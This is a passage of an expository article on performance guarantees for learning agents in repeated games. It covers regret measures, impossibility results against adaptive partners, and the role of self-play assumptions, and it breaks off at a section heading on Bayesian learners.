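# Performance guarantees for learning agents in repeated games and the role of self-play

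## Repeated games, learning agents and the parts of a guarantee

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choices in every round and can react to what happened in earlier rounds. For example, two shops that set their prices every morning are playing a repeated game. A learning agent is a player that adjusts its behaviour based on what it has seen the others do. Game theorists have studied learning agents since at least 1951, when George Brown proposed a procedure called fictitious play, and many computer scientists began studying them in the early 2000s.

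Much of the theory consists of performance guarantees, which are theorems that a given learning procedure will eventually play well under stated conditions. The most common condition is self-play, meaning that all players use the same learning procedure. Someone who deploys a learning agent may know little about who the other players will be, so it is unclear how useful a guarantee that assumes self-play is in practice.

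### Games, histories and strategies

The game that the players repeat is called the stage game. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) defines it as a finite set of players, each with a finite set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are from *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021), with the row player's payoff first.

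| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player gains one unit by defecting, whatever the column player does, getting 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The same is true for the column player. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each.

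Repetition matters because it lets players respond to each other. A history is the full record of actions up to some round. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each of a player's next actions after every possible history. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four outcomes per round, so there are more than a million possible histories after ten rounds. Even in a three-round version, a player who never randomises has 2,097,152 strategies to choose from. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, argue that it is unreasonable to expect players to think through a space of that kind.

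A stationary strategy ignores the history and uses the same probabilities in every round. "Always defect" is stationary, and so is "cooperate with probability 0.7". Tit-for-tat is not: it cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats whatever the opponent did last. ("Opponent" is a neutral word in this literature. It covers any other player, friendly or hostile.)

A learning algorithm is a procedure that yields a strategy for each game it is given and adapts to observed play. Within any one game, a learning algorithm is itself a strategy, so the distinction between the two is partly a matter of emphasis. Shoham and colleagues distinguish model-based learners, which estimate the opponent's strategy and respond to the estimate, from model-free learners, which only track how well their own actions have done. What an agent can learn also depends on what it can observe. In the most studied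 setting, players know the payoffs and observe each other's actions, but not the probabilities with which they chose them.

### Yardsticks for play

The usual measure of success is the average payoff per round, or the limit of that average if the game goes on forever. The common alternative, discounting, gives later rounds less weight. Conitzer and Sandholm (2007) note in *AWESOME* that an agent that maximises the limit is indifferent to what happens in any finite set of rounds, however large.

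A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the other players' given strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, constant defection is the best response to a stationary opponent, but not to tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so its long-run average is 1. Constant cooperation earns 3 per round, and no strategy has a higher long-run average. Alternating between defection and cooperation, for example, earns 4 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.

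In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. The stage game above has exactly one, mutual defection. The repeated game has others. For example, when both players use tit-for-tat and care about long-run averages, neither can improve on an average payoff of 3 by switching strategies. A theorem about "convergence to Nash equilibrium" can therefore mean different things depending on whether it refers to the stage game or the repeated game.

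The security value is the highest average payoff that a player can secure whatever the others do:

$$SV_i = \max_{\pi_i} \min_{\pi_{-i}} V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s strategy, $\pi_{-i}$ is the strategies of all the other players, and $V_i$ is player $i$'s expected average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the security value is 1, because a player who always defects gets at least 1, and no player can average more than 1 against an opponent who always defects. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the security value is 0, which a player can guarantee by choosing each of the three moves with equal probability.

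An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other available outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because mutual cooperation is better for both players. The other three outcomes in the table are efficient, including the two in which one player gets 4 and the other gets nothing, so an efficient outcome need not be fair.

External regret compares what an agent earned with what the best single action would have earned against the moves that the opponents actually made. If the agent played $a_t$ and the opponents played $b_t$ in round $t$, its external regret after $T$ rounds is

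$$R_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, u(a, b_t) - u(a_t, b_t) \,\big]$$

where $u$ is the agent's payoff function. Game theorists call an algorithm no-regret if $R_T/T$ falls to zero or below in the long run against every opponent.

Regret is measured against the moves the opponent actually made, even if the opponent would have responded differently to different play, as tit-for-tat does. In ten rounds against tit-for-tat, an agent that always cooperates earns 30. Defecting against the same ten cooperative moves would have earned 40, so the agent's regret is 10. An agent that always defects earns 4 + 9 × 1 = 13, less than half the cooperator's total, but has zero regret because no fixed action does better against the one cooperation and nine defections it faced. Shoham and colleagues make this criticism of no-regret learning, which leads to permanent defection in the infinitely repeated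 Prisoner's Dilemma. Another measure, policy regret, accounts for how opponents would have reacted to different play.

### The four parts of a guarantee

With these terms in hand, a guarantee about average payoff can take the following general form. For every stage game in some class $\mathcal{G}$, every opponent in some class $\mathcal{C}$, and every number of rounds $T$ above some threshold $T_0$,

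$$\Pr\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t) \;\geq\; B - \varepsilon\right] \geq 1 - \delta$$

The guarantee is that, after enough rounds, the agent's average payoff is very probably no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ below a benchmark $B$. Its strength depends on the games and opponents it covers, the benchmark it uses and the time it requires. A guarantee that is strong in one of these respects may be so weak in another that it guarantees almost nothing.

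Guarantees often apply only to a narrow class of games. Conitzer and Sandholm describe an earlier algorithm, WoLF-IGA, whose proof covers only games with two players and two actions each, and assumes that each player can see the other's action probabilities. The Prisoner's Dilemma is within the size limit, but Rock-Paper-Scissors exceeds it because each player has three actions.

A guarantee may cover opponents that are stationary players, copies of the algorithm, players with a short memory, or any players. It can also set different payoff requirements for different classes of opponents. In 2004, for example, Powers and Shoham required a near-best-response payoff against a chosen class (targeted optimality), about the security value against everyone else (safety), and a good payoff in self-play (compatibility).

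The main choice of benchmark is between convergence to an equilibrium and a level of payoff. Agents that converge can still earn low payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that converge to the equilibrium of the stage game get a payoff of only 1 each. "Convergence" is also ambiguous, because it may refer to the strategies themselves or only to the frequencies of past actions. An agent that never randomises can match the frequencies of a randomised equilibrium by cycling through its actions.

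Time is the easiest part of a guarantee to overlook. Many classic results hold only in the limit, and Powers and colleagues object that such a property places no requirement on performance in any finite period. An agent could lose for a million rounds and still satisfy it. Finite-time guarantees address this by bounding $T_0$. In DiGiovanni and Zell's version of Powers and Shoham's criteria, $T_0$ grows at most polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of outcomes of the game and the spread of its payoffs.

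Fictitious play illustrates the parts of a guarantee well because its simplest guarantee is short. It learns a best response to a stationary opponent. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) describe the procedure in *Learning Mixed Equilibria* as follows. The learner starts with a weight for each of the opponent's actions and, after every round, adds one to the weight of the action it has just seen. It then divides each weight by the total to estimate the probabilities of the opponent's next move, and plays the action with the highest expected payoff against that estimate. In an example from Shoham and colleagues, the opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors has played Rock, Scissors, Paper, Rock, Paper. With initial weights of zero, the learner estimates probabilities of 0.4 for Rock, 0.4 for Paper and 0.2 for Scissors. Its expected payoff is then −0.2 for Rock, 0 for Scissors and 0.2 for Paper, so it plays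 Paper.

The guarantee covers any finite two-player stage game in which the learner knows its own payoffs and sees the opponent's actions. The benchmark is reasonable because a stationary opponent never reacts, so the best reply in a single round is also the best reply in the repeated game. The proof uses the law of large numbers. Over many rounds, the observed frequencies of the opponent's actions approach their true probabilities, and once they are close enough, every inferior action has a lower estimated payoff than the best reply.

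How long that takes depends on the opponent. Against one who plays Rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each, Paper is the best response and earns 0.1 per round. The learner ranks Paper above Rock only while Scissors makes up less than a third of the moves it has seen. The chance that this condition fails is still roughly one in five after 100 rounds, and about one in a hundred after 1,000. The learner needs longer against opponents closer to an even mixture, with no upper limit, so no single number of rounds is enough for all stationary opponents. Under a weaker benchmark, where the learner need only come within $\varepsilon$ of the best response, a fixed number of rounds suffices with high probability, because confusing two nearly equal actions barely lowers the learner's payoff.

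The guarantee covers only stationary opponents. Against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, fictitious play defects in every round, because defection is the better action against any estimate it could form. It averages 1 per round when 3 was available. It can do worse against a hostile opponent. Fudenberg and Levine point out in *Conditional Universal Consistency* (1999) that an opponent who can predict a deterministic rule can defeat it, and fictitious play is deterministic apart from ties. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an opponent who keeps the same counts can work out the learner's next move and beat it every time, so the learner gets −1 per round although its security value is 0.

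Making the opponent another fictitious player does not help in general either, since Conitzer and Sandholm note that fictitious play does not always converge in self-play. Each copy treats the other as stationary, although both are adapting. Fudenberg and Kreps regard the belief in stationary rivals as internally inconsistent for this reason, asking "why should a player imagine that his rivals are so different from himself?"

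### Three meanings of self-play

A guarantee against stationary opponents does not imply a guarantee between copies of the same algorithm. Theorists have to prove the second separately, with self-play as a hypothesis of the theorem. Shoham and colleagues define self-play as the case in which all agents adopt the learning procedure under consideration, but a proof may also require more than that. Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm, AWESOME, provably reaches a Nash equilibrium of the stage game against copies of itself, but the proof requires every copy to have computed the same equilibrium beforehand. Conitzer and Sandholm find this natural in players that share an algorithm, but it is still an extra condition, which two copies with different equilibrium-finding routines could violate in a game with several equilibria.

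Elsewhere in AI, self-play is a way of training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself, and they list Go, chess, poker and video games among its successes. In their framework, a new policy (a rule for choosing actions, now usually a neural network) trains against opponents drawn from a pool of policies, and then joins the pool. Those opponents may be earlier versions that no longer learn, and the finished policy may also stop learning once its developers release it. A theorem about two algorithms that learn simultaneously therefore need not apply during training or after release. Training also changes what the payoffs mean. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of an agent that plays soccer repeatedly just for practice, where it makes little sense to ask how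 the agent values the points it scores.

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) treats the two uses of "self-play" separately. It discusses "Self-Play" alongside "Mixed-Play" when covering which algorithms the agents use, and "Policy Self-Play in Zero-Sum Games" in a later chapter.

Self-play can also occur in deployment, as when two companies license the same bidding program and their copies meet in an auction. An update by one company could end the self-play. Whether the deployed programs are still copies is an empirical question that neither a proof nor a training run can settle. A theorem about copies applies to the auction only if the programs are copies in the sense the proof requires and the auction belongs to the class of games it covers. Thousands of practice rounds against earlier versions provide evidence about play against similar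 programs, but they don't establish how the program will fare against a player running a different, unknown strategy or algorithm.

In a game with more than two players, an agent may face both a copy of itself and a player that is not a copy. Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two influential criteria, which require an algorithm to play a best response when the other players become stationary and to converge in self-play. Powers and colleagues found that neither criterion applies when some players run the algorithm and others are stationary from the start.

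Economists have made similar simplifications. In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, a reply to Shoham and colleagues, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) acknowledge that many papers on interacting learners assume either a single agent on each side or a population whose members share the same information and beliefs. They add that agents probably differ in their beliefs in most of the intended applications, and they consider it very important for the theory to account for this.

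The learning procedures can be used in far more settings than the theorems about them cover. Most of the results that Shoham and colleagues surveyed assumed self-play, and most assumed only two agents. They asked whether these assumptions were a matter of "technical convenience", or whether learning among many agents, or among agents with different procedures, is for some reason less relevant.

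## Why no learner can be promised success against every opponent

Shoham and colleagues asked whether theorists assume self-play only for convenience. Part of the answer is that a theorem has to assume something about the opponents. A learner can find out how an opponent reacts only by making moves, and moves that one opponent rewards may turn another against the learner. So no algorithm can earn as much against every opponent as it could have if it had known that opponent's strategy from the start. This is true even if no opponent punishes a mistake permanently.

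### Regret that counts the opponent's reactions

External regret is a poor measure here, because it ignores the opponent's reactions. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use adaptive regret instead. They fix a set $E$ of alternative strategies, called experts, and compare the learner's strategy $\pi$ with the best of them against the opponent's strategy $\phi$:

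$$R^{\text{adapt}}_E(\pi,\phi)=\max_{e\in E}V(e,\phi)-V(\pi,\phi)$$

Here $V$ is the learner's expected long-run average payoff. The first term is the average payoff the learner would have received by following the best expert from the first round. This comparison holds the opponent's strategy fixed but lets the opponent's moves change in response to the expert's.

External regret and adaptive regret can rank strategies in opposite orders. Against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, constant defection has lower external regret than constant cooperation. But when these two strategies are the experts, constant defection has an adaptive regret of 3 − 1 = 2 per round, and constant cooperation has none.

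An algorithm can even reduce its external regret by harming itself, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". They imagine an action that provokes the opponent into making every action equally bad in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating this action does terribly, but its regret stops growing because every alternative in the comparison does just as badly.

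### Mistakes that cannot be undone

An opponent that never forgives is the simplest obstacle to avoiding adaptive regret. In an example from Loftin and Oliehoek, the learner chooses the row and the opponent chooses the column. The table gives the learner's payoffs.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The learner faces one of two opponents and doesn't know which. One plays column 1 for as long as the learner plays row 1, and switches to column 3 for ever if the learner plays row 2. The other plays column 2 for as long as the learner plays row 2, and switches to column 3 for ever if the learner plays row 1. Game theorists call such strategies grim triggers. Against either opponent, the learner could average a payoff of 2 by always playing the correct row.

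If the learner opens with row 1, it can average at most 1 against the opponent that rewards opening with row 2. If it opens with row 2, the same limit applies against the other opponent. Suppose it opens with row 1 with probability $p$ and then sticks to its choice. It averages $2p+(1-p)=1+p$ against the first opponent and $2-p$ against the second. These sum to 3, so the lower one is at most 3/2, which the learner reaches at $p=1/2$. It then has an adaptive regret of 1/2 against each opponent, which later learning cannot reduce.

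Arora and colleagues' 2012 paper has a starker version, in which the opponent responds only to the learner's first move. The opponent picks the action the learner is most likely to play first. If the learner opens with that action, it suffers the maximum loss in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. With two actions, the learner has at least a one-half chance of suffering this loss. After the first round, the learner's current action never affects its loss, so external regret is zero throughout.

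Loftin and Oliehoek argue that these seemingly spiteful opponents could matter even among players who want to cooperate, because a well-meaning agent might switch to a safe fallback if its partner's first moves are not what it expected. Column 3 in the table is such a fallback, since it yields 1 whatever the learner does.

### Flexible and open-ended partners

A theorist can exclude unforgiving opponents by assumption, but must then ask how much else the assumption excludes. Loftin and Oliehoek compare two such assumptions. They call the opponent a partner because they study cooperation.

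Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo introduced the stricter assumption, flexibility, in 2003. A partner is flexible if the learner can judge every expert within a bounded time, whatever has happened before. Formally, each expert $e$ has a long-run value $\mu_e$, and there are constants $c$ and $r>1/4$ such that after every history, $s$ further rounds of following $e$ give

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{1}{s}\sum_{n=1}^{s}u(a_n,b_n)-\mu_e\right|\le c\,s^{-r}$$

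where $n$ counts the rounds since the learner began following $e$. Tit-for-tat is flexible with respect to constant cooperation and constant defection. The learner's earlier behaviour affects only the first of the $s$ rounds, and changes its payoff by 3, so the average over the trial is within $3/s$ of the true value. A trial of 30 rounds is enough to judge either expert to within 0.1, even after a million rounds of defection. Grim triggers are not flexible, because an expert's value depends on whether the learner has already set off the punishment.

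De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm gives each expert control for longer and longer periods, and it has no adaptive regret against flexible partners. In *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, Poland and Hutter (2005) extended the method to infinitely many experts and calculated its convergence rate. Against opponents such as tit-for-tat, which the best expert can bring back to good behaviour in a fixed number of rounds, the shortfall per round shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/10}$. At that rate, halving it can take about a thousand times as many rounds. They can improve the rate to nearly $T^{-1/3}$, but with a larger constant factor.

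Flexibility excludes many ordinary learners, including fictitious play. Suppose the partner in the table above shares the learner's payoffs and uses fictitious play, so it responds to the frequencies of the learner's past moves. The learner plays row 1 for 100 rounds and then switches to row 2. Row 1 remains the more frequent past move for another 100 rounds, so the partner plays column 1 and the learner earns 0 in each of them. The partner is then indifferent for one round, and after that the learner earns 2 per round for as long as it keeps playing row 2.

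A trial of 100 rounds would therefore give row 2 a value of 0, although its true value is 2. The learner would need about 2,000 rounds for its average to come within 0.1 of the true value. If it had first played row 1 for 10,000 rounds, it would need about 200,000. For any constants $c$ and $r$, a long enough opening with row 1 violates the bound, so fictitious play is not flexible. Poland and Hutter's algorithm can handle trial periods that grow more slowly than the fourth root of the time played, but here the necessary period grows in proportion to the time played.

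Yet fictitious play never does the learner permanent harm. Loftin and Oliehoek's weaker assumption captures this. A partner is open-ended if every expert has the same long-run value after every history:

$$V(e,\phi\mid h)=\mu_e\quad\text{for all histories }h$$

An open-ended partner always adapts to the learner eventually, but there is no limit on how long this takes. Every flexible partner is open-ended. Fictitious play is open-ended with respect to constant actions in every finite game where the players have identical payoffs, because an action the learner repeats long enough eventually outweighs the others in the partner's counts.

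### The impossibility theorem

Open-endedness looks like a generous assumption. The learner can recover from any mistake, and it would do as well as the best expert if it ever committed to that expert. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that this is still not enough. Their game is a coordination game in which both players choose a number from 1 to $N$, and the learner earns 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. The experts are the $N$ constant actions. For every $N\ge 3$, every learning algorithm and every $\delta$ between 0 and $(N-2)/N$, there is an open-ended partner against which

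$$R^{\text{adapt}}_E\;\ge\;\frac12\left[\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right]^2$$

The proof tailors the partner to the learner's algorithm, and the partner knows all of that algorithm except the outcomes of future random draws. The proof starts from a partner who chooses numbers uniformly at random. Against this partner, the learner matches with probability $1/N$ whatever it does, and it has nothing to learn. The proof then builds two other partners that the learner can hardly tell apart from the random one.

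The first works against a learner that eventually settles on one action for good. Against the random partner, such a learner will have settled by some round $\tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. It has $N$ actions on which to settle, so there is some action, say 7, on which it settles with probability at most $1/N$. The new partner plays randomly until round $\tau$. After that, it plays 7 whenever the learner has just played 7, and otherwise continues to play randomly. A learner that always played 7 would average 1. But a learner that has settled on another action sees only random play and never finds out. Even if it earned the maximum whenever it had failed to settle in time or had settled on 7, its average would be at most

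$$\delta+\frac1N+\frac1N$$

Its adaptive regret is therefore at least $(N-2)/N-\delta$. With ten actions, the learner averages little more than 0.2 at best, when 1 was available.

A learner that never stops exploring avoids this trap but has the opposite weakness. Each time it switches to a new action, the second partner calculates a number of rounds within which the learner will almost certainly switch again. The partner plays randomly for that long and only then starts to match the learner's action. The partner is open-ended, because any action would earn 1 per round if the learner persisted with it, but the learner almost always switches just before the matching starts. The partner makes its predictions stricter as the game goes on, so that the total chance of its ever waiting too short a time is at most $\delta$. The learner averages about $1/N$, and its regret is at least $(N-1)/N-\delta$.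 Exploration alone causes this loss, whichever actions the learner chooses.

Randomising between the two kinds of behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that the learner never settles against the random partner, and write $x$ for $(N-2)/N-\delta$. The first partner then causes a regret of at least $x-\gamma$, and the second causes at least $\gamma x$. A learner that minimises the larger of the two sets them equal, giving $\gamma=x/(1+x)$ and a regret of $x^2/(1+x)$. Because $x$ is less than 1, this is at least $x^2/2$, the bound in the theorem. The bound is about 0.06 for three actions and close to 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of actions grows.

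The theorem shows that the best-known algorithms for reactive opponents, de Farias and Megiddo's and Poland and Hutter's, can fail because they never stop exploring. Poland and Hutter had already found a similar weakness. In their example, a player who "curses" goes to hell and can return to heaven only by "praying" for as many consecutive rounds as had been played when it began praying. Their algorithm explores so often that it almost surely ends up in hell permanently.

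Loftin and Oliehoek also define a more forgiving measure, open-ended regret, which evaluates each expert from the worst position that earlier play could have put it in. Using this measure does not help, because the two measures are equal against open-ended partners and the same bound applies.

The theorem has limited practical implications because the partner is chosen after the algorithm. It shows that each algorithm has some partner that defeats it, but that partner may be harmless to other algorithms. For example, a player who chose 1 in every round would do perfectly well against the second partner above. Few real partners would cooperate only after calculating exactly when the other player is about to give up. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all open-ended partners at once. It does not apply to self-play, since neither partner in the proof is a copy of the learner.

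The conflict between settling and exploring also appears, in milder forms, in less contrived settings. Poland and Hutter simulated the game of chicken, in which each player wants to defect while the other cooperates, but mutual defection is the worst outcome. Their algorithm learned to dominate any opponent that gives in after a fixed number of consecutive defections, however large. Against a faster learner, an idealised agent called AIXI, it gave in and cooperated. But AIXI did not learn to defect against an opponent that gives in only after many consecutive defections. Poland and Hutter took this as a reason to doubt that any one balance between exploring and exploiting is best against every opponent.

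### Partners that a computer could run

The theorem leaves a gap when all players are computer programs. The first partner in the proof is easy to program. The second is too if the learner is a program that is certain to keep exploring, because the partner can simulate the learner further ahead until a switch is likely enough. But if the learner may randomly decide to settle, the probability of another switch may never reach the required level, and the simulation may run forever. For such mixed learners, the proof may need a partner that no computer could run. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore left open whether some computable algorithm has no adaptive regret against all computable open-ended partners.

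The question still appears to be open as of December 2026, with results on both sides. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) proved that for any countable class of "value-stable" environments, some policy achieves the best possible long-run value in all of them. Computable partners form a countable class because each has a program. But value-stability roughly requires rapid recovery from mistakes, and open-ended partners can recover arbitrarily slowly. Arora and colleagues also describe Ryabko and Hutter's algorithm as intractable.

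*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs strategies that, in any computable game, become approximate best responses to each other with probability approaching 1. The strategies are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually become correct but cannot determine when they have. The result also covers only players who all use strategies from this construction, not arbitrary partners.

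### Policy regret

A different line of work gives up on covering all forgiving opponents, and asks which restrictions on their memory are enough. It began with policy regret, the finite-time relative of adaptive regret. Arora and colleagues' 2012 paper defines it by comparing the learner's total payoff with what the best constant action would have earned if the learner had played that action from the start:

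$$P_T=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a,\ldots,a)-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)$$

The payoff $u_t$ depends on the whole sequence of the learner's moves, so the formula includes the opponent's reactions. Policy regret can grow in proportion to $T$ against the opponent that looks only at the first move, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

If the opponent reacts only to the learner's last $m$ moves, a simple remedy is to group the rounds into batches longer than $m$, play one action throughout each batch, and give a standard no-regret algorithm only the average result. Against tit-for-tat, a batch of ten cooperative rounds averages at least 2.7, and a batch of ten defections averages at most 1.3. An algorithm that would learn to defect by comparing single rounds now gets evidence that cooperation earns more. However, batching slows learning. If the original algorithm's external regret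 grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the policy regret of the batched version grows like $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, these are on the order of 1,000 and 10,000, respectively.

The remedy works only because the opponent's limited memory covers just the learner's moves. An opponent that also sees its own last move can punish the learner forever. The first grim trigger, for instance, needs to remember only one round. It plays column 1 if the last round was row 1 and column 1, and otherwise plays column 3. Once it has played column 3, the last round can never again be row 1 and column 1, so it keeps playing column 3. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games*, point out more generally that an opponent with a sliding window of memory can use its own actions as reminders, so the window does not really limit what it remembers.

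A later paper, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018), shows that low policy regret doesn't imply low external regret, and that the two can be incompatible. In its example, a player that chose the same action in the last two rounds earns 1/2 for repeating it and 1 for switching. If its last two actions differed, it earns 0 whatever it does. The player does best by always playing the same action, which earns 1/2 per round. But external regret treats past actions as fixed, so in every round it counts the 1 that switching would have earned. Any player whose external regret per round goes to zero in this setting ends up with almost no payoff.

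The conflict disappears if both players use no-regret algorithms that are also stable, meaning that the opponent's last few moves barely affect the current strategy. Each player then has low regret in both senses. Several standard algorithms are stable. The result restricts the opponent to a family of algorithms, a condition similar to self-play but looser, because the players don't have to run the same algorithm. Tit-for-tat is not in the family, because its current move depends entirely on the opponent's last one.

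### Repeated Policy Regret

Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object that the 2018 approach compares the learner only with constant actions and allows opponents to react too little. Their own measure, Repeated Policy Regret or RP-Regret, lets the learner, its opponents and the strategies used for comparison all respond to the history of play. In terms of payoffs, it is

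$$\text{RP}_T=\max_{\hat\pi_{1:T}\in\mathcal{K}}U_T(\hat\pi_{1:T},\phi_{1:T})-U_T(\pi_{1:T},\phi_{1:T})$$

where $U_T$ is the learner's expected total payoff over $T$ rounds, and $\pi_{1:T}$ and $\phi_{1:T}$ are the strategies that the learner and its opponents use in rounds 1 to $T$. Players may revise their strategies during the game. The learner competes with the best sequence of strategies $\hat\pi_{1:T}$ in a comparison class $\mathcal{K}$. If a comparison strategy departs from what the learner did in round 5, the opponents may react in round 6 and in every later round, and the measure counts all of these effects.

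The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how RP-Regret differs from external regret. In Liu and colleagues' version, each player gets 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players minimise external regret, their average play converges to mutual defection, which gives each of them 0.2 per round. Two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 per round, but each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, since defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 1. Their RP-Regret is at most 0.4 over the whole game, however long it lasts. A player who defects early loses at least as much from the later loss of cooperation as they gain, so the only profitable deviation is to defect in the final round.

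Low RP-Regret is impossible in general without limits on the comparison strategies and on everyone's memory. Liu and colleagues prove that each limit is necessary by giving an example in which regret grows in proportion to $T$. In the first, an opponent chooses the side of a coin that the learner is less likely to guess. The learner is wrong at least half the time, but a comparison strategy that can change freely each round would always be right. The comparison strategies must therefore change slowly. They must also have imperfect recall, because a fixed strategy with perfect recall can tell which round it is from the length of the history and make the same correct guesses.

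The opponent's memory needs a limit too. Liu and colleagues add two signalling moves to the opponent's side of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 used earlier. The opponent opens with one of the signals, which determines whether it will copy the learner's first move or do the opposite. It then repeats the resulting action for ever, which never requires it to look back more than one round. The opponent knows the learner's probabilities and picks the signal that makes permanent defection at least as likely as permanent cooperation. The learner then averages at most 2.5 per round, whereas always playing the action that suited the signal would have secured permanent cooperation and at least 3 per round.

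Liu and colleagues therefore replace a fixed memory window with gradual forgetting. If two histories agree on their last $L$ rounds, the probability of any action after one must be within a factor of $1-\gamma^{L+1}$ of its probability after the other, for some constant $\gamma<1$. With $\gamma=1/2$, an action's probability can differ by only about 0.1 per cent between histories that agree on the last nine rounds. The condition also applies when $L=0$, so an action that is possible after one history must be possible after every other. Deterministic tit-for-tat fails this condition because its opponent's last move determines its action. The algorithms therefore have no guarantee against tit-for-tat, even though it is the motivating example and the measure gives sensible results for it.

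Minimising RP-Regret is computationally hard because a strategy affects the payoff in later rounds through products of probabilities. This makes the problem non-convex, so a method that improves the strategy step by step can get stuck. One of the three algorithms Liu and colleagues propose assumes an oracle, a subroutine that solves non-convex optimisation problems. The algorithm achieves low RP-Regret under conditions close to the necessary ones, but the oracle may be infeasible to run.

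Another algorithm minimises a local version of the measure, which considers changing the strategy in only one round at a time. This problem is convex, so ordinary gradient descent works. The theorem requires $\gamma$ to be at most 1/8 in two-player games, which is a severe restriction. Under this limit, a randomised tit-for-tat could cooperate at most about 53 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperates, compared with 47 per cent after its opponent defects.

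The last algorithm minimises RP-Regret itself, provided the opponents also change their strategies slowly. It treats the last $M$ rounds as the state of a larger game and optimises the long-run frequencies of states and actions, which makes the problem convex. It requires all players to have bounded memory and to give every action some minimum probability. A tit-for-tat player that errs 10 per cent of the time meets both requirements. Both convex methods use the opponents' past action probabilities after every possible history, including histories that never occurred. Players in most repeated games don't have this information.

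If all players achieve low RP-Regret over a long block of rounds and then repeat the block's strategies indefinitely, they form an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. After every history, each player's strategy is nearly a best response, at least among slowly changing alternatives. Permanent mutual defection is also such an equilibrium, so the players need not cooperate. In experiments with Stag Hunt, where players earn 1 each for hunting stag together and 0.5 each for hunting hare together, those who minimised the local measure reached the better equilibrium more often. These experiments are evidence about self-play, because both players used the same method.

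### Other restrictions, and where self-play fits

Similar limits apply to games in which actions also change a shared state. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves that learning from a reasonable amount of experience is impossible in these games if the opponent has unbounded memory or changes how it reacts over time. Even without these problems, learning remains hard when the learner has very many strategies to choose from, so the paper also assumes that the opponent reacts similarly to similar strategies. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) again assumes an opponent with bounded memory and a fixed rule for responding.

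Researchers can also restrict how an opponent reasons or what population it comes from. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest requiring that a partner's reactions be rational given its beliefs about the learner. This would exclude the contrived partners in their proof, but they leave the corresponding guarantees to future work. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) considers partners from a population whose members already cooperate well with one another. The learner first watches them play among themselves, and needs far fewer observations than it would to imitate them outright.

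Self-play is one restriction among these, alongside bounded memory, flexibility and slow change. The others describe how an opponent reacts and leave its algorithm open, whereas self-play specifies the algorithm. A guarantee of one kind need not imply the other, because a learner that does well against flexible partners may not be flexible itself. Loftin and Oliehoek observe that the usual assumptions tend to fail when the other agents run equally capable learning algorithms, and a copy is by definition equally capable. (Learners that reason from prior beliefs have a related difficulty, since each one's beliefs must allow for the other's.)

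Self-play is also a much narrower restriction than the others. Infinitely many strategies have bounded memory, but once the game and the algorithm's settings are fixed, a copy of the learner can follow only one. A proof about self-play can therefore use every detail of that strategy, including that the copy isn't designed to exploit the learner.

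## Bayesian learners and beliefs that must include the other learner

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the opponent might be using. After every round it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to them. The prior therefore determines which opponents the learner can handle. The learner does not try to do well against every forgiving opponent, which Loftin and Oliehoek proved impossible. If the opponent is also a Bayesian learner, its strategy depends on its own prior, so each learner's prior must allow for the strategy that the other's prior produces.

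### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

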